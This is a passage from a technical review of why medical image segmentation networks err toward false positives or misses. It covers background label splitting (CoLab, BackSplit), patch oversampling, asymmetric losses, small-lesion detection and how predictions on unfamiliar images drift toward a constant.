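| Kidney tumour, CT | 140 / 70 | 74.9 | 83.2 | 71.9 | 1.16 |
| Colon tumour, CT | 88 / 38 | 45.6 | 53.9 | 45.3 | 1.19 |
| Vestibular schwannoma (a benign tumour of the balance nerve), MRI | 176 / 46 | 84.3 | 91.2 | 80.5 | 1.13 |
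| Stroke lesion, MRI | 145 / 75 | 58.5 | 68.2 | 58.6 | 1.16 |
| Pancreatic tumour, CT | 197 / 84 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 0.83 |

Four of the six networks marked roughly 13% to 19% too much. The liver network showed no tendency either way, and the pancreatic network marked about 17% too little. Li and colleagues' phrase "systematic over-segmentation" is therefore too strong for the six tasks together.

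The pancreatic exception could even support their explanation, because the pancreas label already divides the tumour's background into two parts, as their proposed remedy would. But they did not train a network on pancreatic tumours without that label, so they have no comparison to test this.

### How a varied background could produce false positives

In a two-class task, a single background label covers liver, bowel, bone, fat and air. To reduce its loss, the network has to give all of them a high background logit and a low target logit. Li and colleagues argue that it does so with generic filters, which respond to features these tissues share but are poor at telling background from target. The network therefore fails to map the background to one compact cluster of logits, and the tissues that most resemble the target get logits similar to the target's.

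Their plots show each pixel as a point, with its target logit on one axis and its background logit on the other. The decision boundary is the diagonal where the two are equal. In the liver, kidney and schwannoma tasks, the target pixels form a compact cluster, while the background pixels are spread so widely that some cross the diagonal and become false positives.

The earlier example with normally distributed scores, where both error rates were 15.9%, shows why this spread produces more false positives. If only the background scores spread out, to a standard deviation of 1.5, the classifier flags 25.2% of the background and still misses 15.9% of the targets. Most background scores start below the threshold, so a wider spread puts more of them above it.

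The liver network fits this account less well. It missed about as much tumour as the amount of background it wrongly marked as tumour, and a spread in the background scores cannot explain the missed tumour.

Li and colleagues hypothesise that the width of the spread indicates how varied a class is. Their experiments changed the labels of the background but not its contents. Testing the hypothesis directly could involve training one network on scans cropped to the liver and another on whole abdomens with the same tumours.

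The background logits looked much the same on training scans as on test scans. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks underfit, meaning they fail to fit even the images they were trained on. If so, the false positives already occur on training images. The study gives no evidence about the effect of a shift, and Li and colleagues leave shifts between data sources to future work.

A wide spread of background scores could still make a network more sensitive to a shift. In the earlier example with a threshold of 3, a scanner that raised every score by 0.5 increased false positives only from 0.1% to 0.6%. With a background standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the same scanner increases them from 2.3% to 4.8%, while one that lowers every score by 0.5 reduces them to 1.0%. The varied background makes the number of false positives change more, but whether it rises or falls depends on the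 scanner.

### Splitting the background into subclasses

If a single background label covers too much, it can be split into several. Li and colleagues first did this by anatomy. They gave the liver-tumour network a separate label for the liver, the kidney-tumour network one for the kidney, and the schwannoma network labels for six groups of brain tissue. Each network can then use some of its filters for each tissue. Only the target matters at test time, so confusing one background tissue with another does no harm.

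Anatomical masks take experts a long time to draw, so Li and colleagues also built a method, CoLab, that invents the subclasses. It trains a second network, the label generator, alongside the segmenter. Each round works as follows:

1. The generator looks at the scan and gives every background pixel a set of probabilities over *t* subclasses. Target pixels keep their label.
2. Background far from the target goes into one common subclass, so that the generator's choices matter only nearby. The generator has full weight up to a distance *m* from the target, and beyond that its weight is exp(−(d − m) / 20) at distance *d*. In most tasks *m* is 30, so the weight has dropped to 0.37 at a distance of 50.
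3. The segmenter takes one trial step of training on these labels.
4. The program measures the loss on the target class alone after the trial step, and adjusts the generator to make that loss smaller.
5. The segmenter takes its real training step, using labels from the adjusted generator.

The fourth step is the important one. Let θ stand for the segmenter's weights, L_seg for its loss on all the classes and L_target for its loss on the target. The trial step changes the weights to

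θ′ = θ − α ∇L_seg(θ),

where α is the step size and the gradient ∇ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a small step,

L_target(θ′) ≈ L_target(θ) − α ∇L_target(θ) · ∇L_seg(θ).

The target loss falls most when the two gradients point the same way. The generator therefore learns to divide the background so that learning to distinguish the subclasses also improves segmentation of the target. The program updates the generator only occasionally, both to save time and because labels that change too often disrupt training. The method adds 20% to 30% to the training time.

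The table gives the results with both kinds of subclass. For learned subclasses, it shows the number of subclasses that gave the best Dice score, except for stroke lesions, where it shows six although four gave a slightly higher Dice score (62.6%).

| Target | Background subclasses | Dice (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Precision (%) | Predicted / true volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumour | Anatomy, 2 | 62.8 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 0.90 |
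| | Learned, 2 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 67.3 | 0.93 |
| Kidney tumour | Anatomy, 2 | 79.9 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 1.07 |
| | Learned, 2 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 1.06 |
| Colon tumour | Learned, 2 | 48.9 | 53.9 | 50.3 | 1.07 |
| Vestibular schwannoma | Anatomy, 6 | 88.2 | 90.9 | 86.2 | 1.05 |
| | Learned, 4 | 89.0 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 1.06 |
| Stroke lesion | Learned, 6 | 61.7 | 66.7 | 65.7 | 1.02 |
| Pancreatic tumour | Learned, 2 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 63.2 | 0.80 |

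The learned subclasses raised precision in every task and hardly changed sensitivity. They reduced the surplus in all six tasks, by 4 to 13 percentage points of the true volume, and changed the deficit by no more than about 4 points. This is good evidence that they act on false positives in particular, as the proposed mechanism requires. They brought the networks that over-segmented closer to the true volume, but pushed the liver network, which had shown no bias in either direction, into under-segmentation.

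How the background is split also matters. Li and colleagues also tried sorting background pixels by brightness alone. For stroke lesions, this raised precision from 58.6% to 70.5% but cut sensitivity from 68.2% to 60.7%, so the network went from marking 16% too much to marking about 14% too little. For colon tumours, the Dice score fell slightly.

Splitting a label changes more than the variety within it. An organ mask also gives the network useful information about where the organ is. CoLab needs no extra annotation, but its labels depend on distance from the target, so they also provide information about location. Li and colleagues suggest that two subclasses work best in the abdomen because they mostly convey where the target lies. The loss changes too, because it has a term for each class. If the network marks a patch of liver as tumour, the error now raises the "liver" term as well as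 the "tumour" term.

Splitting the background into liver and the rest would add false positives if the scores stayed the same and the program simply picked the most probable class. For example, it would label a pixel with probabilities of 0.4 for tumour, 0.3 for liver and 0.3 for the rest as tumour, although the pixel's total probability of being background is 0.6. The improvement in the scores must have outweighed this effect.

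### Oversampling and the loss as rival causes

Two ordinary features of the training could produce the same tendency even without a varied background. The first is how the training patches are chosen. A whole scan is too large to process at once, so Li and colleagues trained on patches of 80 × 80 × 80 voxels. They forced half of the patches to contain some of the target and drew the rest at random. *Progressive Growing of Patch Size* (2025) reports that nnU-Net, by default, also forces 50% of patches to contain some of the target when it trains on two patches at a time, and 33% when it trains on more.

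This makes targets more common in training than in real scans. Suppose a tumour fills 5,000 of a scan's 5 million voxels, a prevalence of 0.1%. A block that contains the whole tumour is about 1% tumour, so the training blocks average about 0.54%. If this were a pure prevalence shift, then by the correction formula, a network calibrated on the blocks would give a probability of 0.5 to voxels whose true probability in a whole scan is about 0.16.

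Oversampling blocks that contain a tumour also oversamples the tissue around the tumour, so the change is not a pure prevalence shift. Tissue far from tumours becomes too rare in the training data. The extra false positives should therefore appear mainly in distant tissue that looks like tumour. Some of the liver network's false positives were in such tissue, in organs outside the liver.

*Tumor Delineation For Brain Radiosurgery by a ConvNet and Non-Uniform Patch Generation* (2018) supports this directly, though without figures. In preliminary experiments, sampling target voxels with a probability of 0.5 led to many false positives, and the developers reduced the probability to 0.25. Developers still tune this share. For retinal lesions, *Automated 2D and 3D Segmentation of AMD and DME Lesions in OCT* (2026) tries 50%, 70% and 100%, and also tries pasting crops of shadows into the training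 scans as examples of background that the network might mistake for a lesion.

The second alternative explanation is the loss function. Li and colleagues trained on the sum of cross-entropy and soft Dice, and soft Dice tends to favour larger masks where short stretches of the outline are uncertain.

Neither oversampling nor the Dice term easily explains why splitting the background helped, because Li and colleagues used the same sampling and type of loss with and without the split. Either could explain part of the original tendency to over-segment, and perhaps also the 6% or 7% excess volume that the kidney, colon and schwannoma networks still produced with learned subclasses. Retraining the unsplit networks with random patches, and with cross-entropy alone, would show how much each contributes.

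If the loss caused the surplus, the extra area should thicken the tumour's outline, whereas confusion with other tissue should often produce separate patches. Li and colleagues tested the effect of keeping only the largest connected region of each mask. The kidney network's precision rose from 71.9% to 79.8%, its sensitivity fell from 83.2% to 79.2%, and its volume ratio dropped from 1.16 to 0.99. The schwannoma network's precision rose only from 80.5% to 82.0%, and its volume ratio was still 1.07. By rough arithmetic, about two fifths of the kidney network's surplus lay in detached patches, while most of the schwannoma network's surplus was attached to the tumour. The loss is therefore a more plausible cause of the surplus for the schwannoma than for the kidney tumours, although tissue next to a tumour can also resemble it.

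Other training choices also affect the balance between false positives and false negatives. *Advanced Tumor Segmentation in PET/CT Imaging* (2026) compares ways of training nnU-Net to find tumours throughout the body and reports that they trade off the two errors differently. Z-score normalisation, which rescales the brightness of each scan to a standard mean and spread, significantly reduced false positives. The background anatomy was the same throughout, so a varied background alone does not determine which way a model errs.

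### Later tests of the remedy

*BackSplit* (Saluja, Cihangir and colleagues, 2025) tested the anatomical version of the remedy on five scan datasets. They trained each network once with labels for the target alone and once with extra labels for nearby organs. The table gives the average Dice scores for a 3D U-Net.

| Target | Scans | Dice, one background class (%) | Dice, split background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
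| Kidney cyst, CT | 489 | 17.9 | 45.7 |
| Pancreatic tumour, MRI | 92 | 47.8 | 52.5 |
| Lung tumour, CT | 415 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Tumours throughout the body, PET/CT | 1,611 | 38.8 | 44.4 |
| Seven kinds of abdominal lesion, CT | 484 | 27.2 | 31.9 |

Of the seven abdominal lesions, segmentation got worse only for kidney stones, from 19.5% to 16.4%. The method also helped when another network produced the organ masks. Part of the gain seems to come from the extra output alone. In one test on kidney cysts, adding a class without labels raised the Dice score from 20.3% to 24.7%, but real organ labels raised it to 53.0%.

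This replicates the benefit of splitting the background but not the claim about the direction of error. Saluja and colleagues state that their method markedly reduces false positives, but they report only Dice and two measures of the distance between outlines, which don't separate false positives from misses. One of their illustrations contrasts a false detection with a good mask, but they write in the caption to a larger set that ordinary training frequently misses small or faint lesions.

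Their theory doesn't predict a direction either. It concerns Fisher information, which measures how precisely the training data determine the network's weights. Merging several background classes into one can only lose information, and the loss is

information with separate classes − information with merged classes = average variance of *s*, given the merged label and the image.

Here *s* is the gradient that a labelled pixel contributes to training when the classes are separate. Merging liver and bowel averages their gradients and discards the difference, so information is lost only if the two classes would change the weights differently. With less information, the estimated probabilities vary more from one training set to another, but the variation is as likely to raise them as to lower them.

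The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the true probabilities and that the training set is large. Li and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation, that the network underfits, meaning it cannot fit its training data. The same remedy could work for either reason, but only underfitting would make the network err consistently in one direction.

Some of Saluja and colleagues' results also don't fit well with underfitting. If the problem were a lack of capacity, larger networks should be less affected. On kidney cysts with a single background class, a network with 102 million parameters scored 25.3% and one with 19 million scored 29.1%, though the two differ in design and training method, so this is only weak evidence. When Saluja and colleagues added organs one at a time on the PET/CT scans, the first gave a clear gain and the rest had mixed effects. CoLab also gained little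 from using more than two subclasses in most tasks. If variety were the whole problem, one would expect further splitting to keep helping, at least for a while.

In *Background Splitting*, Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues (2020) applied a version of the remedy to whole images, but with the opposite diagnosis. They trained classifiers to recognise a few species of plants and animals among 579,184 photographs, with every other species labelled as background. They used a network trained on everyday objects to sort the photographs into 1,000 rough groups, and trained the classifier to predict the group as well as the species. With a single target species, 99.98% of the images were background, and the method raised mean average precision, a score based on how highly the classifier ranks the true examples, from 10.6 to 52.9.

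The background in this task was at least as varied as the inside of an abdomen, yet Mullapudi and colleagues write that ordinary training produces models that "ignore the rare positives", which would mean misses. Their score measures ranking, so it does not confirm that the errors were mostly misses. Still, the contrast with Li and colleagues suggests that the share of targets in training matters more than the variety of the background. Li and colleagues forced targets into half of their patches, whereas ordinary training on the photographs included targets only as often as they occurred. Li and colleagues' group had earlier found under-segmentation when target examples were scarce.

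A background's resemblance to the target may also matter more than its variety. Air, bone and fat make a CT background varied, but a network is unlikely to mistake any of them for a liver tumour. On every data set in *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection* (2026), a brain-lesion detector's false positives were extreme values in the fluid around the brain and slightly unusual white matter.

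Developers of cancer-detection systems already choose background labels on this basis. In a PET scan, tumours stand out because they absorb a radioactive tracer, but some healthy organs absorb it too. *GLOW-FDG* (2026) adds labels for organs such as the brain, heart and bladder because they often absorb the tracer and could be mistaken for lesions. *A Unified Vision-Language Model for PSMA PET/CT Report Generation, Visual Question Answering* (2026) does the same for ten groups of organs, with a tracer used in prostate cancer.

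### Scans without a target and unfamiliar backgrounds

Li and colleagues left out the tumour-free liver scans, so their liver networks were never trained on a liver without a tumour. Such a scan would differ from the training data even if it came from the same scanner. It can also contain features that are easily mistaken for lesions. *Generalizable automated ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation with vision transformers* (2025) counts false-positive voxels on lesion-free scans because artefacts there may closely resemble real strokes.

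*Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) used nnU-Net to predict, from scans taken without contrast dye, which brain tumours would light up after the dye was injected. Of the 1,109 test scans, 117 had no enhancing tumour. The Dice score excludes these scans, so it does not reflect false positives on them. Scan by scan, the network had a sensitivity of 91.5% and a specificity of 74.4%, so it flagged about 30 of the 117 negative scans and missed about 84 of the 992 positive ones.

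Misses outnumber false alarms in this test set only because 89% of its scans show enhancement. The two would be equal at a prevalence of 75%, according to the crossover formula. At a clinic with a lower prevalence, the same network would produce more false alarms than misses if its error rates stayed the same.

One defence is to screen out target-free images before segmentation. *Development and evaluation of intraoperative ultrasound segmentation with negative image frames* (2021) places a classifier before the segmenter to do this. A stricter threshold on the classifier lets through fewer empty frames, but it most noticeably increased the number of frames in which the system missed a target.

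Healthy scans from different scanners provide a closer test of unfamiliar backgrounds. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) tested a range of anomaly detectors on three groups of healthy people scanned under different protocols, using thresholds set on separate scans with several types of lesion. False-positive rates differed between the groups and were highest overall on a set of scans from weaker, 1.5-tesla magnets. The background can therefore change the number of false positives when no target is present. But these detectors flag anything that departs from a normal brain, so an unfamiliar scan is more likely to trigger them than to trigger a network trained on labelled tumours. The healthy scans also had no lesions to miss, so the experiment cannot show whether misses rose too.

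*R²Seg* (2025) makes the strongest claim about the direction of error under a shift: that existing segmenters produce numerous false positives on kinds of tumour outside their training data. It adds a step that rejects doubtful regions. Without that step, the system marked much more background as tumour and its specificity fell. This shows that the step removes false positives, but the same comparison on familiar tumours would be needed to show that unfamiliar tumours caused them. The paper also acknowledges that the step may discard real tumours.

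A cleaner way to isolate false positives is to remove the target and keep the rest of the image. *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (2025) does this for models that segment whatever object a user names. It replaces the object with a similar one, leaves all other pixels unchanged, and measures how large a mask the model still draws. A medical version could replace a tumour with healthy tissue, which would show how often a network marks a tumour on a familiar background when none is present. Repeating the edit on scans from a new hospital would show how much an unfamiliar background raises that rate.

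## Training experiments: scarce target examples and under-segmentation

Three of the five researchers who reported over-segmentation in 2022 had earlier reported under-segmentation. Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker (2019), in *Overfitting of neural nets under class imbalance*, trained networks to mark brain tumours and small abdominal organs, using fewer and fewer patients. As the number of patients fell, the networks missed more of the target in new scans, but their precision hardly changed. Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker (2021), in *Analyzing Overfitting under Class Imbalance in Neural Networks for Image Segmentation*, added stroke lesions and kidney tumours. They conclude that networks that overfit, or do much better on their training images than on new ones, tend to under-segment small targets.

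These scans contain, on average, about 123 background voxels for each voxel of kidney, 713 for brain-tumour core, 1,769 for stroke lesion and 6,737 for kidney tumour. Li and colleagues drew training samples from each class with equal probability, which made the samples much more balanced than the scans. The networks therefore trained on tumour often enough, but repeatedly on the same few tumours.

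### Misses rise and false positives do not

The table gives the 2021 results on test scans, before any clean-up of the masks. The last column is again sensitivity divided by precision.

| Target | Training scans | Dice (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Precision (%) | Predicted / true volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-tumour core, MRI | 95 | 69.5 | 66.4 | 83.8 | 0.79 |
| | 38 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 83.2 | 0.73 |
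| | 19 | 62.8 | 56.9 | 81.6 | 0.70 |
| | 10 | 51.0 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 0.54 |
| Stroke lesion, MRI | 145 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 62.2 | 0.91 |
| | 73 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 55.3 | 0.88 |
| | 43 | 22.9 | 22.4 | 52.3 | 0.43 |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 140 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 84.8 | 0.92 |
| | 70 | 75.6 | 73.7 | 83.9 | 0.88 |
| | 14 | 54.9 | 47.9 | 77.5 | 0.62 |
| Kidney, CT | 140 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 0.99 |
| | 14 | 93.7 | 91.7 | 96.9 | 0.95 |

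The kidney-tumour network shows the pattern most clearly. Cutting its training set from 140 scans to 14 left its surplus at about 14% of the true volume but raised its deficit from about 22% to 52%. The stroke network's false-positive surplus fell from about 35% to 20%, but its precision also fell by ten points because its true positives fell even faster.

Li and colleagues also report that specificity stayed above 0.999 throughout, and take this as a sign that predictions on the background are stable. Specificity is weak evidence of this, much weaker than the steady surplus. With 6,737 background voxels for each voxel of kidney tumour, a specificity of 0.999 would allow false positives totalling nearly seven times the tumour's volume.

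The usual defences against overfitting did not prevent under-segmentation. The brain-tumour network was trained without them to make the effect easier to see. The other two networks also under-segmented, even though they were trained with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images (flipped, rotated or brightened, for example).

In the 2021 study, a network trained on five abdominal scans had lower sensitivity than precision for all thirteen organs. It found 25.8% of the gallbladder at a precision of 78.4%, and 28.4% of the portal and splenic veins at 91.5%. It also found only 28.8% of the stomach, which Li and colleagues did not count among the rare classes. A clean-up step that kept only the largest region of each organ may explain part of this. Stomachs also differ a lot between patients in shape and contents, and five scans cover little of that range. The number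 of different examples may matter more than the number of voxels.

### Why the target logits fall

Li and colleagues compared logits on training and test scans to find out where the misses came from. Background pixels had similar logits on both, but target pixels had weaker logits on the test scans, closer to the decision boundary and sometimes across it. This difference between training and test logits grew as the training set shrank. In the kidney task of the 2021 study, it was largest for the tumour, the rarest class.

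They attribute this to how filters fit the training data. A filter multiplies the values in a small part of the image by a set of weights and adds up the results. For patterns of equal strength, the sum is highest when the pattern matches the weights. If the training set has only ten tumours, the network can reduce its loss by fitting some of its filters to those ten. The training tumours then get very high target logits. A new tumour matches these filters only partly, so its target logit is lower and it may end up on the wrong side of the boundary. The background is too large and varied to memorise this way, so the network has to fit it with more general filters, which work about as well on new scans. Misses therefore rise while false positives stay the same, as in the earlier example where only the target scores fell.

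The logit plots show the shift directly, but memorisation by special filters is an interpretation, since neither study examined the filters. The experiments also don't separate the effect of scarcity from that of imbalance, because removing patients removes target and background together and leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. Keeping the same tumours and varying the amount of background around them could isolate the effect of imbalance.

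Work on whole images found a similar gap between training and test. *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after removing images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. The network memorised the training images almost perfectly but did poorly on new images from the small classes. *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) suggests that a large class may contain subgroups that resemble the rare class, and that a network can then treat the rare examples as mislabelled members of the large one. Confusion with particular kinds of background is therefore another possible cause of misses.

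### Losses that treat the two classes differently

Giving the target more weight in training did not help. When Li and colleagues raised the share of tumour samples from 50% to 80%, sensitivity with ten brain scans fell from 42.6% to 38.3%. A loss that weighted sensitivity eight times as heavily as precision gave a sensitivity of 40.2%. They point out that a network can reach nearly perfect accuracy on its training targets. There are then almost no missed targets left to penalise more heavily.

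Soft Dice did no better, although theory predicts that it gives larger masks than cross-entropy where the outline is uncertain. Its sensitivity on brain tumours was lower than cross-entropy's at all four training-set sizes (38.7% against 42.6% with ten scans). The prediction assumes that the network is appropriately uncertain, but a network that has memorised its training tumours has little uncertainty during training for soft Dice to act on.

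Li and colleagues therefore changed the losses so that they treat target and background differently. The asymmetric large margin loss is the simplest to write out. For a target logit *a*, a background logit *b* and a margin *m*, it is

target pixel: −log [exp(a − m) / (exp(a − m) + exp(b))]

background pixel: −log [exp(b) / (exp(a) + exp(b))].

The first line subtracts *m* from the target logit before computing the loss, and the second is ordinary cross-entropy. For a target pixel with a − b = 1, which has a probability of 0.73, ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of 0.31. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.69, as if the probability were 0.5, so training pushes the logit higher. The program drops the margin after training, so a new tumour's logit can be somewhat lower than those of the training tumours without crossing the boundary. The original, symmetric loss applies the margin to both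 classes and leaves the boundary midway between them. With ten brain scans, it gave a sensitivity of 38.3%, against 50.6% for the asymmetric version.

The margin also has the side effect of favouring somewhat larger masks wherever the label is uncertain, even in a network that doesn't overfit. If a pixel has probability μ of being target, minimising the expected loss makes its target logit the larger one whenever μ exceeds 0.5 / [0.5 + 1 / (1 + exp(−m))], which is 0.41 for *m* = 1.

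The other asymmetric methods follow the same idea. Focal loss reduces the penalty on pixels the network already classifies well, and the asymmetric version does so only for background. Mixup blends pairs of training images, and the asymmetric version labels many blends of tumour and background as tumour. The table compares ordinary training with a combination of these methods.

| Target | Training scans | Sensitivity (%) | Precision (%) | Predicted / true volume |
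|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-tumour core | 10 | 42.6 → 64.7 | 78.6 → 71.5 | 0.54 → 0.90 |
| | 95 | 66.4 → 77.0 | 83.8 → 77.8 | 0.79 → 0.99 |
| Stroke lesion | 43 | 22.4 → 34.2 | 52.3 → 47.1 | 0.43 → 0.73 |
| | 145 | 56.8 → 62.4 | 62.2 → 61.5 | 0.91 → 1.01 |
| Kidney tumour | 14 | 47.9 → 54.1 | 77.5 → 77.1 | 0.62 → 0.70 |
| | 140 | 78.3 → 82.7 | 84.8 → 85.0 | 0.92 → 0.97 |

With ten brain tumour scans, the combination found more of the tumour than ordinary training did with 38. For the other two targets, adding patients helped far more than the new losses did. Increasing the number of stroke scans from 43 to 73 raised sensitivity to 48.5%, whereas the combination raised it to only 34.2%.

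With the smallest training sets, the surplus rose along with sensitivity, more than doubling for brain tumours, from about 12% to 26%, and nearly doubling for stroke lesions. Li and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest region of each mask to remove the false positives. But stroke patients often have several lesions, and this step cut the combination's sensitivity with 43 scans from 34.2% to 27.9%.

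Ordinary augmentation improved kidney tumour segmentation more than any of the asymmetric methods. With 14 scans, it raised sensitivity from 32.9% to 47.9% and precision from 62.8% to 77.5%. Augmenting the tumour samples more heavily than the background samples raised sensitivity by another 2.5 points but lowered precision by 3 points.

Lowering the threshold would be an easier remedy than any new loss. Li and colleagues argue that a threshold chosen on validation scans may not suit new ones, but they report no experiment that tests this.

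### Opposite errors on the same data

The 2021 and 2022 studies used the same collections of kidney and stroke scans, with the same number of scans for training and for testing, but their networks erred in opposite directions. The table compares the baseline networks trained on the full training sets.

| | Kidney tumour, 2021 | Kidney tumour, 2022 | Stroke lesion, 2021 | Stroke lesion, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
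| Training / test scans | 140 / 70 | 140 / 70 | 145 / 75 | 145 / 75 |
| Network | 3D U-Net | 3D U-Net | DeepMedic | 3D U-Net |
| Loss | Cross-entropy + soft Dice | Cross-entropy + soft Dice | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy + soft Dice |
| Healthy kidney | Own label | Background | – | – |
| Sensitivity (%) | 78.3 | 83.2 | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| Precision (%) | 84.8 | 71.9 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| Predicted / true volume | 0.92 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.16 |

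Training-set size was the same, so it can't explain the difference. For kidney tumours, network type and loss were also the same, and the clearest difference is the label for healthy kidney. Li and colleagues tested its effect in 2022 by retraining their network with a separate kidney label. The surplus fell from about 33% of the true volume to 22%, compared with 14% in the 2021 study, so the label accounts for roughly half of the gap in false positives. It also explains most of the false positives far from the tumour. The 95% Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the predicted and true outlines are, fell from 120 to 55, close to the 2021 network's 48.

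The kidney label does not explain the misses. The 2022 network's deficit was about 17% without the label and 16% with it, while the 2021 network's was 22%. Sampling may explain the 2021 network's larger deficit. The 2022 study forced half of the patches to contain tumour. If the 2021 study sampled background, kidney and tumour equally, only about a third of its samples would have centred on tumour. The two studies may also have divided the patients differently. Nobody has tested either explanation.

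For stroke lesions, both baselines put all healthy tissue in a single background class, so labels cannot explain the reversal. The network, the loss and the augmentation all changed between the studies, and any of them could have caused it. The added soft Dice loss is an obvious candidate, but it lowered sensitivity in the brain-tumour experiments.

The direction of the stroke result also depends on post-processing. When Li and colleagues kept only the largest region of each mask, the 2022 network's sensitivity fell to 57.1% and its precision rose to 68.1%. This changed the network's output from about 16% too much marked area to about 16% too little.

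The two proposed mechanisms are compatible. General filters can keep background logits the same on new scans, as Li and colleagues argued in 2019, and still give some background tissues logits close to the target's, as they argued in 2022.

A network may therefore make both errors, and whether it reports too many targets or too few depends on which error is more common. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, spreading out the background scores raised the false positive rate to 25.2%. With equal numbers of target and background images, false positives are still more common if the target scores also fall by 0.25, because the network then misses 22.7% of the targets. If the target scores fall by 0.5, it misses 30.9%, and misses are more common.

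The papers support both parts of this account, that target logits fall with fewer training patients and that splitting the background reduces false positives. It is an inference that the balance between these effects decides the direction of the error, since neither study varied the labels and the number of patients together. Training the 2022 kidney network, without a kidney label, on 14 scans instead of 140 could test this. If the account is right, the 16% excess should become a shortfall.

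### Small targets and pretrained models

Both studies trained their networks from scratch. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on millions of images, and adapt it to their task. Such a model already has general filters, so it may be less likely to memorise a few tumours. Even so, the 2025 survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* reports notable success on large organs but describes small, irregular or poorly defined lesions as a significant challenge.

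Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared U-Nets trained from scratch with the smallest version of DINOv2, a model pretrained on 142 million unlabelled photographs. They adapted DINOv2 to find polyps in colonoscopy images, lesions in breast ultrasound and lesions on skin. The adapted model had higher sensitivity than the U-Nets on all eight external test sets, although one of these repeats images from another. Its advantage grew as the training set shrank, most clearly for polyps. One would expect this if pretraining reduces the need to memorise.

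On test images from the same source as the training images, however, the adapted model missed small lesions more often than the U-Nets did. Coarse resolution is a plausible cause. DINOv2 represents an image as a grid of patches, and Kutlusan and Li added only a minimal decoder to turn these into a mask, so a small lesion may occupy too few patches to stand out. Memorisation is an unlikely cause, because the U-Nets had no pretraining and should have been more prone to it. The results provide little evidence about larger models or more elaborate decoders.

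Pretraining also doesn't remove a rare class's disadvantage when only the last layer is retrained. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Training moves every training image that would fall inside the margin, or on the wrong side, to the margin's edge. New images aren't moved this way, so some of them land on the wrong side.

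In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 15% of them in the rare class, training pushed more than half of the rare class to the edge of the margin. The common class was much less affected. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of dogs and deer, using features from a pretrained network and a training set of 555 images, 10% of which showed deer. They show that giving the classes different margins based on their size is crucial for limiting the loss of accuracy on the rare class. The asymmetric large margin loss is based on a similar idea.

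*Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) reports that networks trained with standard losses give almost no response to most of the small lesions they miss in brain scans, so lowering the threshold cannot recover them. On one data set, four other types of network trained with a standard loss found no more small lesions, but training with a new loss that also scores lesions individually recovered many.

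The paper suggests that standard losses penalize a network only slightly for missing small lesions. If a patient's lesions fill 10,000 voxels in total, missing a 10-voxel lesion lowers an otherwise perfect Dice score only from 1 to 0.9995.

This differs from the 2019 and 2021 account, in which the network learns its training targets too well. Checking whether a network finds the small lesions in its own training scans would help distinguish the two explanations. If it finds them there but misses similar ones in new scans, it has probably memorised the training lesions. If it misses them in both, the loss is the more likely cause. The new loss had the same kind of drawback as the asymmetric losses, since it produced small false positives along with the additional detections.

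## Experiments that alter the test images

The training experiments mostly tested networks on scans from the same collections as their training scans, so they show which way a network tends to err but not how unfamiliar images change that tendency. A more direct test is to keep the network fixed and alter the test images, for example by blurring them or moving an object onto another background. The correct label stays the same, so any change in the errors must come from the alteration.

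### Strange images and constant predictions

Many researchers expect a network to behave erratically on images unlike those it learned from, and often to be confidently wrong. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As inputs became stranger, the predictions became more alike and moved towards a constant. This constant was often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input at all, which is the output *f* that minimises

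average of L(f, y) over the training labels y,

where L is the training loss. For cross-entropy, the best blind guess is the class mix of the training set. If 10% of the training images contain the target, it is a probability of 0.1 for every image.

Kang and colleagues used eight data sets, seven of images and one of product reviews. Some shifts were artificial, such as noise and blur, and others were natural, such as sketches in place of photographs or skin images from patients in another country. They measured how much a test set differed from the training set by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not separate them, and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

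They measured the distance from the best blind guess with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the test images:

distance = average of Σ p_k log(p_k / π_k).

Here p_k is the network's probability for class *k* and π_k is the share of class *k* in the training set. With two equally common classes, a confident prediction of 0.99 has a distance of 0.64, and a less confident one of 0.6 has a distance of 0.02. The distance fell as the strangeness score rose, for both convolutional networks and transformers and for three different loss functions.

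Kang and colleagues acknowledge that both measures have limits. A test set with only one kind of familiar image gets a high strangeness score even if the network handles it well. Distances can be compared only between test sets with roughly the same class mix. They also have no sign, so they do not show which kind of error becomes more common.

### Why the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies its input features φ(x) by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias *b*, a set of numbers that do not depend on the image:

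output = σ(W φ(x) + b),

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions in the space of features, and the features of training images lie mostly along those directions. Those of an unfamiliar image lie partly along others, so W φ(x) is smaller. The next layer shrinks the signal further, and by the last layers the biases largely determine the output.

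Kang and colleagues observed the signal shrinking in networks that classified rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. They also calculated what the output would be if the signal at a late layer were zero. The remaining constants gave almost exactly the best guess possible without seeing the image.

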